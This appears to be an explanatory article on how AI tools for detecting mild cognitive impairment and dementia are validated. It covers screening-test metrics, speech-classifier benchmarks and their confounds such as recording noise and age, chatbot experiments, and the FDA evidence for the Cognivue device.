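# Validating AI systems that assess cognitive decline

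## Cognitive screening and how its accuracy is measured

Cognitive screening means giving someone a short test of memory and thinking to decide whether they need a fuller examination. Doctors and nurses have done this on paper for about fifty years, mostly with people over 65. Software can now do part of the job, and some of it uses material that wasn't produced as a test, such as a recorded phone call, a doctor's notes or months of chat with a companion device. To validate these systems, researchers compare their judgments with a reference standard, an established test or clinical diagnosis that they treat as correct, and count the mistakes.

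### Mild cognitive impairment, dementia and diagnosis

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Dementia is decline severe enough to interfere with daily life. Clinicians distinguish the two by daily function (Altuna, *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, 2026). If two people do equally badly on a memory test, the one who still handles her own bills and medicines has MCI, while the one who no longer can has dementia. In the US, about 10% of people aged 65 and over have dementia and about 20% have MCI (Alzheimer's Association, *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*, 2026).

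Neither term names a disease. Alzheimer's disease, in which the proteins beta-amyloid and tau build up in the brain, is the most common cause of dementia, but it seldom occurs alone. In one autopsy study of 447 older people whom doctors believed to have Alzheimer's dementia, only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's and no others. Depression, untreated sleep apnoea, thyroid problems and the side effects of medicines can all cause similar symptoms, which may go away with treatment.

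Experts also disagree about whether a diagnosis of Alzheimer's requires symptoms. *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025) sets out the view of a work group sponsored by the Alzheimer's Association that doctors should define the disease by its biology, which changes long before memory does. Altuna reports that the International Working Group objects to diagnosing people who have no impairment on biological evidence alone. Biological signs and cognitive impairment don't always occur together. A Norwegian population study found biological signs of Alzheimer's in 60% of older people with dementia, 33% of those with MCI and 24% of those with no impairment. So even a test that measured memory perfectly would be a poor detector of Alzheimer's disease, and a developer who claims to detect it from speech or drawings needs to check the claim against biological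 measurements.

A diagnosis takes several kinds of evidence. Under Alzheimer's Association guidance for primary care, the doctor takes a history from the patient and from a care partner, usually a relative, who can say whether the person has changed. The doctor asks about daily activities, mood, senses and movement, gives a brief cognitive test, examines the patient, and orders routine blood work and a brain scan. The doctor then judges how impaired the person is, which abilities are failing, and what is probably causing the impairment. Harder cases go to a specialist, who may add hours of neuropsychological testing, a spinal fluid sample or a scan for amyloid. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared two blood tests for Alzheimer's biomarkers in people who already have symptoms. One helps specialists detect amyloid plaques, and the other helps primary care doctors rule out Alzheimer's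 changes.

### What the paper tests ask

Three brief tests recur in research on AI screening, often as the reference standard: the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) and the Saint Louis University Mental Status examination (SLUMS). Each is scored out of 30, and a lower score means worse cognition. The points and cut-offs below come from the Alzheimer's Association's *Validated Brief Cognitive Assessment Tools* (2026).

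| | MMSE | MoCA | SLUMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 5–10 | 10 | 7 |
| Knowing the date and place | 10 points | 6 | 3 |
| Recalling words after a delay | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing a clock or copying a figure | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Everything else | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Score that suggests impairment | 23 or below | 25 or below | 26 or below (24 without high school) |

"Everything else" covers tasks such as counting down from 100 by sevens, repeating a sentence, naming animals or following a three-part instruction. Saint Louis University's *SLUMS Examination* gives a fair idea of what such a test is like for the patient. In the Australian form, the examiner names an apple, a pen, a tie, a house and a car, and asks the patient to remember them. The patient then does a sum about shopping with $100 and names animals for a minute before the examiner returns to the five objects. Later the patient hears a short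 story about Kate, a stockbroker who raises three children in Sydney, and answers four questions about it. One question is about the state she lived in, which is not given in the story.

A third of the MMSE's points are for knowing the date and place, and only three are for delayed recall. Altuna describes the test as weak on subtle memory and planning problems, with a ceiling that lets able people score normally while they decline. The MoCA's developers designed it to detect people the MMSE misses. According to the literature review in *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI*, the MoCA flagged 90% of people with MCI in their original study, and the MMSE flagged 18%.

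### Why many cases go undiagnosed

Most people with MCI have no diagnosis of it. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* modelled how many MCI cases the US Medicare population over 65 should contain and found diagnoses for 7.9% of them in 2017 to 2019. *MCI is underdiagnosed among Medicare beneficiaries in the United States* (Couch, Ugoh and colleagues, 2025) followed the insurance claims of people whose survey answers and test results fitted MCI, and found a recorded diagnosis for 10.6% by 2022. Claims miss diagnoses that doctors made but never coded, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Dementia is diagnosed more often, though around half of people who have it remain undiagnosed even in high-income countries, according to the reports cited in *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment*.

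Doctors often notice cognitive decline. According to evidence gathered in the same study, the barriers to taking it further include short appointments, poor reimbursement, doubt about mild cases, reluctance to apply a stigmatised label and a tendency to attribute decline to normal ageing. Patients also often don't raise the problem. In a large US telephone survey, 54% of those who said their memory or thinking was getting worse had not discussed it with a health professional. Couch and colleagues found lower odds of diagnosis among people who went to the doctor alone, but the link did not hold up in their fullest statistical model, which included few diagnosed people.

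This gap is the usual argument for automated screening. Software needs little of the doctor's time and gives every patient the same instructions. Only trials, however, can show whether patients gain from earlier detection.

### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

Screening identifies which people in a group need further assessment. Diagnosis determines what is wrong with one person, and monitoring tracks that person over time. Developers tend not to distinguish these tasks clearly, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

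The SLUMS is a sound screening test that can be unreliable for tracking decline. In its guidance for the *SLU Mental Status Exam*, Saint Louis University describes the test as a screening tool that cannot replace a clinical diagnosis. It advises giving the test no more than once a year in most cases, because frequent repeats may inflate the score. An app that gave the same questions every month could therefore make a declining person look stable. The university also warns that nobody has validated a fully virtual version.

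A cutoff can also miss a decline. Someone whose MoCA score drops from 30 to 27 is still in the normal range, but the drop may reflect real decline. It may also reflect a bad day, since people with Alzheimer's have good and bad ones. To tell the two apart, a developer has to know how much a person's score varies when their cognition hasn't changed, and a single comparison of healthy and impaired groups cannot show that. Altuna likewise notes that a digital measure may separate groups well but still be unsuitable for tracking an individual.

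### Four kinds of AI system

Scored digital tests are the closest to the paper originals. The patient draws, taps or answers on a screen, and software scores the result. Speech classifiers estimate the chance of impairment from the sound of a recording, such as pauses and tremor in the voice, or from the words. Record readers search doctors' notes or transcripts of visits for signs of decline that nobody followed up. Conversational agents talk with the person, either in a single interview about memory or, as an AI companion, over months of ordinary chat. A companion that also assesses its user is called a dual-role system.

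Across these types, Altuna distinguishes active assessment, where people knowingly perform a task, from passive measurement, where software infers their condition from everyday behaviour. A speech classifier can be used for either. A patient may describe a picture as part of an assessment, or the software may analyse a call about something else. The second case is passive detection, which spares people a test but can easily leave them unaware that anyone is assessing them.

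### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom it does not flag. A flagged patient wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common impairment is among the people tested, as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

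Take 1,000 people and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 10% are impaired, there are 100 impaired people, and the tool flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 20% of the 900 others, which makes 180 false alarms. Of 260 flags, 80 are right, or 31%. Now give the same tool to a group in which half are impaired:

| Share impaired | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Flags that are right | All-clears that are right |
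|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% | 97% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 40 | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 80% |

The positive predictive value is *Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)), where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *p* is the share of people who are impaired. The 97% in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because telling all 1,000 people that they were unimpaired would be right 90% of the time.

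Researchers tend to test their tools in groups like the one in the bottom row. Cornacchia, Bonvino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Screening for Early Identification of Cognitive Impairment*, reviewed 30 studies of digital tests and reported that 53% of participants had MCI. The samples they list add up to about 39%, which is still roughly double the share among older Americans. A predictive value from such a study will not hold for patients in a general waiting room.

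Paper tests have the same problem. Tortora, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *MMSE in primary care practice*, compared MMSE scores with earlier dementia diagnoses for 154 older people in northern Portugal. With the usual cut-off of 24, the test flagged 37 of the 53 people with a diagnosis and 34 of the 101 without one. Just over half of those flagged had a diagnosis, in a group that health professionals had already picked out as probable dementia cases. Lowering the cut-off to 21 reduced the false alarms from 34 to 18 but raised the missed cases from 16 to 23.

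Every cut-off trades missed cases against false alarms, and which error matters more is a judgment about consequences. Tortora and colleagues consider missed cases worse because they delay care. The MoCA's recommended cut-off also favors catching cases. *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs* reports that Cochrane reviewers found four studies that used this cut-off. In those studies, the test caught at least 94% of people with dementia but wrongly flagged 40% to 50% of those without. In *Meta-analysis of Montreal cognitive assessment diagnostic accuracy in amnestic mild cognitive impairment*, Malek-Ahmadi and Nikkhahmanesh (2024) pooled studies of the MoCA and found that unimpaired participants scored just under 25 on average, which is on the impaired side of the recommended cut-off. The best cut-off ranged from 17 to 27 across studies, partly because schooling affects scores.

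To compare tools without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that the tool ranks a random impaired person above a random unimpaired one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The MoCA had an AUC of 0.84 for memory-related MCI in the pooled studies, though results varied widely and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. The MMSE had an AUC of 0.75 in Portugal. The AUC is useful for ranking tools, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a clinic will face.

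Measured sensitivity also depends on how severe the cases are. Among the Portuguese participants, all those with severe symptoms on a separate rating scored below the MMSE cut-off, as did 88% of the moderate group, but only about a third of those with mild or very mild symptoms did. A developer who recruits patients with obvious dementia will therefore report a higher sensitivity than the tool will have for the early cases it is meant to find.

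In *The Rapid Online Cognitive Assessment for the Detection of Neurocognitive Disorder* (2025), researchers in Canada asked 46 neurology patients to copy a cube and a pair of overlapping loops and draw a clock on a tablet. SketchNet, a compact image-recognition network, scored the drawings. The tool flagged 16 of the 17 people who were impaired according to the MoCA or a similar paper test, a sensitivity of 94%. It also flagged 10 of the 29 others, so 16 of its 26 flags (62%) were correct. At the same error rates, only about 23% of flags would be correct in a population where 10% of people were impaired.

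Even that result may be too favorable, because the researchers chose the pass mark using the same 46 people on whom they then scored the tool. External validation guards against this by testing a finished tool on people and sites that played no part in building it. The participants' average age was also only 49, and the study counted people as "impaired" if they scored low on another brief test.

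The evidence for the paper tests is thinner than their long use suggests. Tampi, Rentz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments*, searched 25 years of research on ten brief tests, including the MoCA and SLUMS, and found 41 usable studies. They split the results into 21 analyses by test, setting and language, but could pool data in only three, all for the MoCA.

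### Why these patients are vulnerable

Someone wrongly told that their memory is failing is less able to object than someone wrongly told that their cholesterol is high, who can ask for another blood test. Disputing a finding of memory loss requires the abilities in doubt, and relatives or doctors may take the denial as another symptom. In the 10% example above, 180 out of 1,000 people would be wrongly told that they have a problem.

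Consent to monitoring can also lapse. A woman may understand and accept monitoring when it starts but no longer understand it two years later, while the device is still running in her home. Under the Association's guidance, doctors assess at the outset whether the patient can take part in setting goals, involve a care partner early, and ask permission before speaking frankly about their findings. The Canadian drawing study included substitute decision makers when seeking consent from impaired patients. These safeguards depend on appointments, where someone can notice a change and ask again.

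Outside medicine, a dementia diagnosis can prompt a review of someone's driving licence, lead a family or bank to take control of their money, or support a court application for guardianship. Yet people with mild dementia may still be able to drive and work, according to the Association's description of that stage. Only about half of Medicare patients with a dementia diagnosis in their billing records report being told about it. Some of the others may have forgotten, but those who were never told cannot dispute the diagnosis.

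## Tests on recorded speech datasets

Much of the research on detecting dementia from speech uses recordings of people describing the Cookie Theft picture to an examiner. The drawing comes from a test for language disorders and shows a boy on a tipping stool reaching for a cookie jar while a woman dries dishes beside an overflowing sink. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to hesitate more, repeat themselves, have trouble naming things and use vague words. Developers train speech classifiers to detect these signs.

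### From a recording to a label

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech*, compared 18 openly available models, and their procedure is a fair example of how such classifiers work. To classify a recording by its text, they evened out the volume, trimmed silence from both ends and suppressed background noise. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, then produced a transcript. Ordinary transcripts omit pauses, so the researchers marked them with punctuation: a comma for a gap of under half a second, a full stop for up to two seconds and an ellipsis for anything longer. BERT, an older language model, converted the text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in which texts with similar wording and meaning get similar values. The researchers added the person's age and sex to the list. A small neural network, trained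 on recordings of people with known diagnoses, then assigned one of three labels: healthy, MCI or Alzheimer's.

In the audio method, a speech model turns up to 30 seconds of sound into an embedding without using a transcript. The embedding can capture the timing and tone of the voice as well as the words. In an older method, researchers choose the features themselves, such as the rate of "ums" or the total length of the pauses. Some teams still prefer the older method because doctors can understand it.

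With all three methods, the software learns about dementia only in the last step, from the labelled recordings. It learns whatever differences separate the groups in those recordings, whether or not they are related to the disease.

### The shared datasets

Most of the recordings come from DementiaBank, an archive where research groups deposit audio from memory clinics and community volunteers. Its Pitt corpus was for years the main public source. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Google Scholar listed 543 papers citing the corpus.

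| Dataset | Healthy | MCI | Alzheimer's | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, picture task | 243 recordings | – | 306 recordings | English, raw sound |
| ADReSS (2020) | 78 people | 0 | 78 people | Pitt recordings, cleaned |
| ADReSSo (2021) | 115 people | 0 | 122 people | Pitt recordings, cleaned |
| PREPARE | 1,140 people | 268 | 650 people | Ten collections, three languages |
| English part of PREPARE used by Li and colleagues | 703 people | 81 | 405 people | Free speech only |

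The Pitt recordings come from 104 healthy people and 208 with probable or possible Alzheimer's, many of whom took part more than once. ADReSS and ADReSSo were competitions at the speech conference Interspeech. The ADReSS organisers matched patients and controls by age and sex and split them into 108 people for training and 48 for testing. ADReSSo entrants received the audio without human transcripts. In both, about half the people have Alzheimer's and nobody has an MCI label, so a good score shows that a tool can tell diagnosed dementia from healthy ageing but is weak evidence that it can detect the early cases that screening is for.

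The US National Institute on Aging's PREPARE challenge dataset has over 2,000 participants and includes people with MCI, but it has flaws of its own. About 80% of the recordings are in English, 17.5% in Spanish and 2% in Mandarin, and *The Voice of Equity* (2026) points out that every Mandarin speaker has the label MCI. Whisper can identify the language of a recording, so a classifier built on it could learn to label every Mandarin speaker as impaired and be right each time on this dataset. *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (2025) reports that all the Spanish speakers read sentences aloud, which probably tests less than describing a picture or retelling a story, and that 22 files contain only the clinician's voice. Education is missing for about 35% of participants and race for over 90%, which limits checks for differences between groups.

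### The 2026 benchmark of 18 models

Li and colleagues avoided several of these problems by dropping the non-English recordings, the reading tasks and the worst audio, which left 1,189 people. They trained their models on four fifths of these people, tested on the rest, and repeated this five times with different random splits. The table gives the averages for some of the models, with a last row added for comparison.

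| Model | Route | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Audio | 73% | 0.80 |
| Whisper-large | Audio | 70% | 0.78 |
| HuBERT-base | Audio | 68% | 0.75 |
| BERT, pauses marked | Text | 66% | 0.73 |
| BERT, pauses not marked | Text | 66% | 0.72 |
| Data2Vec-base | Audio | 56% | 0.53 |
| Calling everyone healthy | None | 59% | 0.50 |

The best model labeled 73% of people correctly, 14 percentage points more than calling everyone healthy would. That is a real gain, but a smaller one than the 73% suggests by itself. Larger models weren't always better, since Whisper-large did slightly worse than Whisper-medium, which is half its size.

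The main weakness of this dataset is that it includes only 81 people with MCI. Each test round contained about 16 of them, so one more correct answer raises the sensitivity for MCI by six points. A classifier that never used the label MCI would lose only seven points of overall accuracy. AUC gives MCI more weight, because the researchers calculated it for each label against the other two and averaged the results, but this also means that those 16 or so people determine a third of the score. Li and colleagues tried balancing the classes by repeating the rarer cases in the training data, but this made no meaningful difference, and they accept that their models are less reliable for MCI than for Alzheimer's. Alzheimer's cases outnumber MCI cases five to one in this dataset, whereas MCI is more common among older Americans.

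### Diagnosis from silence

Liu and colleagues suspected that classifiers tested on the Pitt corpus were responding to something other than signs of cognitive decline, because they did much better on its raw sound than on the cleaned versions in ADReSS and ADReSSo. They divided 255 recordings of patients and 242 of healthy controls into stretches where the participant spoke, the interviewer spoke or nobody spoke. They then trained wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, on different parts and repeated the tests on other datasets, including one in Mandarin from a Shanghai hospital.

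| Accuracy on | Pitt, raw | Pitt, noise removed | ADReSS | ADReSSo | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording | 97% | 82% | 81% | 78% | 81% |
| Silent parts only | 99% | 63% | 57% | 61% | 57% |

On raw Pitt audio, the model did better using only the silence than using the full recording. Liu and colleagues also trained it on the participants' speech, then tested whether it could predict their diagnoses from the interviewers' speech. It was right 83% of the time, against 64% in the same experiment in Mandarin. These results are most likely due to differences in recording conditions, such as background noise, between patients and controls. After the researchers filtered out steady noise and evened out the volume, the result from silence dropped to 63%, and the result from whole recordings fell to about the level seen on other datasets.

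So accuracy figures from raw Pitt audio, including one of 94% that Liu and colleagues list from an earlier study, can't be taken as evidence about dementia. Classifiers that use human transcripts aren't directly affected. The finding is also relevant to the 2026 benchmark, because PREPARE draws on DementiaBank too. Li and colleagues describe suppressing background noise for the text models but mention no such step for the audio models, which performed better. Differences in microphones and rooms may explain some of that advantage. Testing the audio models on silence alone would help to show whether they do, and it would be easy to run.

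### Age as a shortcut

Voices change with age, and dementia mostly affects older people. If the patients in a dataset are older than the controls, a model can score well by estimating age. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, measured how well this works in Bridge2AI, a North American collection of voice recordings. They ran the same analysis for dementia, using 73 patients with an average age of 75 and 148 controls with an average age of 45.

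An 86-million-parameter audio model trained on the speech recordings had an AUC of 0.895 for dementia. A simple statistical formula that used only each person's age had an AUC of 0.905. The difference was not statistically significant, so for the full group, the audio model showed no measurable advantage over age alone.

When they looked only at people aged 60 to 80, the AUC for age alone fell to 0.60, while the audio model kept an AUC of 0.81. This suggests a real signal from the voice, but the model could have been separating Canadian recordings from American ones, because all 70 Canadians in the dementia analysis were patients and only two of the American patients were between 60 and 80. Shukla and colleagues conclude that this dataset can't give a clean estimate for dementia. For Parkinson's disease, they had enough Americans to check, and the AUC fell from 0.84 on everyone to 0.73 on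 Americans aged 60 to 80.

Two further checks raised similar doubts about the Parkinson's model. Its AUC fell to 0.62 on the same kind of recordings from a release of the dataset in which the sound had been processed differently. Using every speech task in the collection instead of eight selected ones raised the AUC to 0.94, probably because the list of tasks a person had completed indicated their age and health.

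Participants at a summer school with no background in voice research spotted the age problem within hours. Of 13 published studies on Parkinson's and voice that the team surveyed, none had tested how well age and sex alone predicted the diagnosis. Shukla and colleagues recommend that studies report at least the ages of patients and controls, the score of a baseline that uses only demographic facts on the same data, and the score within a restricted age range.

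The gap in Pitt is smaller but still matters. In the version used for *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, the patients averaged 71 years old and the controls 65, and the patients had about two years less schooling. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, age alone would reach an AUC of roughly 0.72. ADReSS removes this shortcut by matching the groups, which is a good reason to trust its lower scores over the higher ones from Pitt. Li and colleagues gave age and sex to all 18 models. That is reasonable for a clinic, where the doctor knows both, but it is unclear how much of the 0.80 came from speech.

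### From picture descriptions to clinic visits

A classifier can pass all these checks and still fail on another kind of speech. *WATCH-SS* (Pugh, Hill and colleagues, Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026) describes a tool meant to listen to ordinary appointments and alert the doctor. It uses features that clinicians recognise: filler words, repetitions, wrong words, vague speech and delays. The researchers tried detecting these in transcripts with simple rules and with GPT-4o prompts, and used the rules in the final system because they are faster and cheaper. A standard machine-learning model then combines the counts into a risk score.

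The AUC was 0.80 on the 48 test recordings in ADReSS and 0.63 on recordings of real outpatient visits at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper reports 24 visits, 12 by patients with cognitive impairment in their records and 12 by patients without. Pugh and colleagues' conference poster reports the same AUC but 27 recordings. Because there were so few visits, the 95% interval for the outpatient AUC is wide, from 0.43 to 0.83. It includes both 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, and the 0.80 measured on ADReSS.

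There are good reasons to expect a drop, though. Someone describing a picture talks without interruption, while a patient answering a doctor's questions speaks in short fragments. Pugh and colleagues blame these fragments and suggest that doctors ask an open question, such as what a typical day looks like. Also, some of the 12 "normal" patients in the comparison group may have had MCI, since most MCI goes undiagnosed and the researchers identified impaired patients by searching the records for terms such as "dementia".

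### Asking a chatbot directly

Large language models can be tested zero-shot, meaning that the user gives the model a transcript and a question without training it for the task or showing it worked examples. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, review the best-known attempt, in which Balamurali and Chen gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard transcripts of the 71 test recordings from ADReSSo. The chatbots could answer Alzheimer's, normal or "Unsure". Averaged over two prompts, accuracy was 52% for ChatGPT-3.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 54% for Bard.

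The chatbots behaved quite differently from one another, which these figures don't show. GPT-4 answered "Unsure" for more than half of the people with Alzheimer's, and each such answer counted as a mistake. A clinic might prefer that to a confident error, but it would still need another way to assess those people. Bard correctly identified up to 89% of the people with Alzheimer's, but it also labelled about 60% of the healthy people as having the disease. Balamurali and Chen noted that the chatbots' training data might have included transcripts of the recordings. All three products are now obsolete, so the study is best read as a record of how early chatbots performed.

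Later attempts went better, mostly when researchers gave the models more help. Omidi and colleagues report that GPT-4 with repeatedly revised prompts separated MCI from normal cognition in 52 people with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 83%. Its AUC was 0.91 on the data used to develop the prompts and 0.80 on the 52 people. On ADReSSo, GPT-4o and LLaMA, an open model from Meta, got F1 scores of 69 to 73 without examples. F1 combines the share of patients found with the share of flagged people who are patients, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on the task raised the scores to as high as 81, slightly below the 83 of a tuned version of BERT. In *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* (2025), researchers added solved examples to the prompt, some with comments written by GPT-5, and reached an accuracy of 82% on ADReSS.

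The most careful recent test is in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model with 7 billion parameters that takes both sound and text. When asked directly about the ADReSS recordings, the model had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained on the numbers from the model's internal layers, as in the audio route above, raised the AUC to 0.89, so those layers held useful information that the model's direct answers didn't reflect. The best version, which also used further training and the model's own written reasoning, reached 0.94. A simple combination of BERT and Whisper also reached 0.94, and with only 48 people in the test set, small differences between methods are not meaningful.

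Wang and colleagues also warn that the reasons a model generates for its verdict can be invented or inconsistent. This matters more than a one-point difference in AUC, because a doctor would use those reasons to decide whether to believe the verdict.

The work was repeated on data from the Longitudinal Early-Onset Alzheimer's Disease Study, which has more than 300 participants. Its researchers confirmed participants' status with biological markers, so the label "Alzheimer's" refers to the disease and not only to the symptoms, which answers a standing objection to this field. Among impaired participants, BERT and Whisper together separated Alzheimer's from other causes with an AUC of 0.89, though the result varied widely between test rounds. The participants were 57 on average, much younger than most people with dementia.

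The models in the 2026 tests are small by today's standards, so these results don't set a limit on how well current systems can perform. In October 2026, Omidi and colleagues found no preregistered study that had tested a screening method based on a large language model in a clinical screening population.

### Accuracy and construct validity

A classifier that passes every test above, with clean sound, matched ages and new patients, may still lack construct validity, meaning that its score may not reflect the ability it is supposed to assess. An examiner sees memory fail when a patient cannot recall five words after ten minutes, but a classifier's risk score of 0.8 for a recording does not show which ability, if any, has failed.

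Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* that researchers have pursued accuracy on benchmarks and lost the logic of clinical testing, in which each task strains one known ability. A classifier that only matches recordings to labels may rely on dialect or background noise, and its benchmark accuracy won't reveal this.

An alternative is to automate the examiner's scoring. One study did this with recordings of 402 Cantonese speakers aged 60 and over who had taken spoken parts of the MoCA and a word-list memory test. For each task, a language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the transcript and identifies what the person said, such as which animals they named. Ordinary code then does the counting, and a second instance of the model checks the result against the transcript and sends back any errors. The final judgment is based on the scores, adjusted for age and schooling.

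The system's scores on the MoCA tasks matched those of human assessors 90.5% of the time. When the language model did the counting, agreement on the ten-minute recall test fell from 94% to 28%. The best version's overall judgment was correct for 85.3% of the 68 people held back for testing, compared with 79.4% for the best BERT classifier, a difference of four people. The reported precision and recall imply that the system missed 7 of the 25 people at risk and wrongly flagged 3 of the 43 healthy people.

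Kang and colleagues conclude that validity and accuracy don't have to be traded off. Their results support this, but are weaker evidence that the system detects Alzheimer's disease. The label was a clinical assessor's judgment of risk, and the sessions included the same tests that the system scored, so the label and the system's scores were probably not independent. The system also relied on human transcripts. It still requires the person to take a test, although the appeal of using speech was that it could avoid one.

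Accuracy on the original dataset doesn't show whether a classifier will work under new conditions. A score that depends on memory or word-finding might still work with a new microphone or in a new clinic, but one that depends on room noise or the volunteers' ages would not. Defenders of ordinary classifiers can reasonably argue that pauses are a meaningful cue, since Li and colleagues cite research linking longer and more frequent pauses to tau in the brain, and that a doctor can use a sign without knowing why it works.

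A feature's clinical name doesn't guarantee construct validity. The rule for vague speech in WATCH-SS flagged around 220 of the 590 utterances in the ADReSS test set, but human annotators had marked only 8 as vague. Pugh and colleagues say the annotations are subjective and probably make the detectors look worse than they are. Even so, a doctor who saw "vague speech" listed as a reason would be reading a count of words like "thing". Ratings by language models also depend heavily on which model is used. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), several models scored how well people picked out the important parts of the picture. The gap between patients and controls was more than one standard deviation in Claude's ratings and about a third of one in LLaMA's.

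The speaking task may matter more than the choice of model. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) describes a German collection in which people first described a picture and later recalled it from memory. A general-purpose model, with no training on the task, classified them as healthy or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Using the description alone, it correctly identified 46% of each group on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding the recall raised the average to 66%.

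## Comparisons with an accepted test or a clinical diagnosis

Archived recordings come with labels that somebody else assigned. Developers can get better evidence by recruiting people, testing them with both the new tool and an accepted examination, and comparing each person's two results. In this paired design, impaired and unimpaired people take the same tests on the same equipment, so the software can't tell them apart by the background noise of different clinics.

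The comparison is fair only if whoever gives one test doesn't know the result of the other, and if everyone takes both. *Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* fails the second condition. It compares a three-minute tablet test with the MoCA in primary care, but includes only patients whom the tablet test had already scored as borderline or impaired, 114 in all. So it can show how many of those results the MoCA confirmed, but not how many impaired patients the tablet test missed.

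A study can meet both conditions and still overstate a system's accuracy, depending largely on which reference standard the researchers choose and how they handle unclear results.

### Cognivue and the SLUMS

In June 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Cognivue, a computerised test for people aged 55 to 95, as an aid to assessment, not a diagnostic device. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's unusually detailed summary of the evidence in its device database.

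The patient sits at a screen on a cart and turns a wheel to keep a cursor over a moving wedge. Two short tasks measure how well the patient moves and sees, and the software adjusts the rest of the test to the results. Four tasks then test perception of letters, words, shapes and motion, and four test memory for the same things. The test takes about ten minutes. The score is the average of these eight tasks, from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or below suggests impairment, and 75 or above suggests none. The maker, Cerebral Assessment Systems, tested 92 people and chose the cut-offs that best reproduced their SLUMS categories.

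It then tested 401 other people at 13 independent-living communities for older adults. One examiner gave Cognivue and another gave the SLUMS and several other paper tests. The columns below show SLUMS results and the rows show Cognivue results.

| | SLUMS: impaired | SLUMS: intermediate | SLUMS: unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognivue: impaired | 60 | 14 | 2 | 76 |
| Cognivue: intermediate | 34 | 46 | 8 | 88 |
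| Cognivue: unimpaired | 13 | 114 | 110 | 237 |
| Total | 107 | 174 | 120 | 401 |

Of the 107 people who were impaired on the SLUMS, 60 (56%) were also impaired on Cognivue. The summary also gives a figure of 82% (60 of 73), which leaves out everyone whom either test classified as intermediate. The 34 people who were impaired on the SLUMS but intermediate on Cognivue therefore no longer count as misses. This second analysis includes 185 of the 401 participants.

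There is a case for leaving out people who scored between 50 and 75 on Cognivue. Its manual tells doctors to draw no conclusion from those scores, so they aren't wrong answers. But the second calculation also leaves out people whose SLUMS score was in the middle, and a doctor using Cognivue wouldn't know who they were.

Leaving out the SLUMS's intermediate range changes the results most for people with good Cognivue scores. Cognivue rated 237 people unimpaired. The SLUMS also rated 110 (46%) of them unimpaired, but it placed another 114 in its intermediate range, which corresponds to mild impairment. Without those 114, agreement rises to 89%. The FDA's summary attributes the disagreement to people who scored 26 on the SLUMS, one point short of unimpaired, but the table doesn't include enough detail to confirm that. Either way, a screening test is supposed to find people with subtle problems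 like these.

Cognivue looks better if a middling score leads to further tests, a rule the FDA's reviewers thought reasonable. Under that rule, it would have referred 94 of the 107 impaired people (88%) and only 10 of the 120 unimpaired people. It would still have missed 114 of the 174 people between those two groups.

The study also excluded some of the people who would be hardest to test, including anyone with poor contrast vision in both eyes or poor dexterity in both hands. It excluded people who made more than four mistakes reading a paragraph aloud, or who couldn't answer three questions about what they had just heard: how long each session lasted, how many there were and how much they would be paid. The last rule protects people who can't give consent, but it is also a small memory test. According to its labelling, the device has not been shown to be safe and effective for people with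 less than 12 years of education.

### A reference standard that moves

Nobody in the Cognivue study received a diagnosis for the comparison. The SLUMS is itself a screening test, so the FDA reports "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, though its summary calls the SLUMS a "reference standard" in some places and a "non-reference standard" in others. If the two tests disagree about someone, the study can't show which was wrong.

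The study does show how steady the SLUMS is, because 358 of the participants took both tests again one or two weeks later. The summary's tables have the two sessions the wrong way round. Their "first test" column lists 175 people as unimpaired on the SLUMS, although only 120 of all 401 participants were unimpaired in the first session. With the labels corrected, the results were:

| | SLUMS, first | SLUMS, second | Cognivue, first | Cognivue, second |
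|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 88 | 55 | 63 | 47 |
| Intermediate | 157 | 128 | 78 | 72 |
| Unimpaired | 113 | 175 | 217 | 239 |

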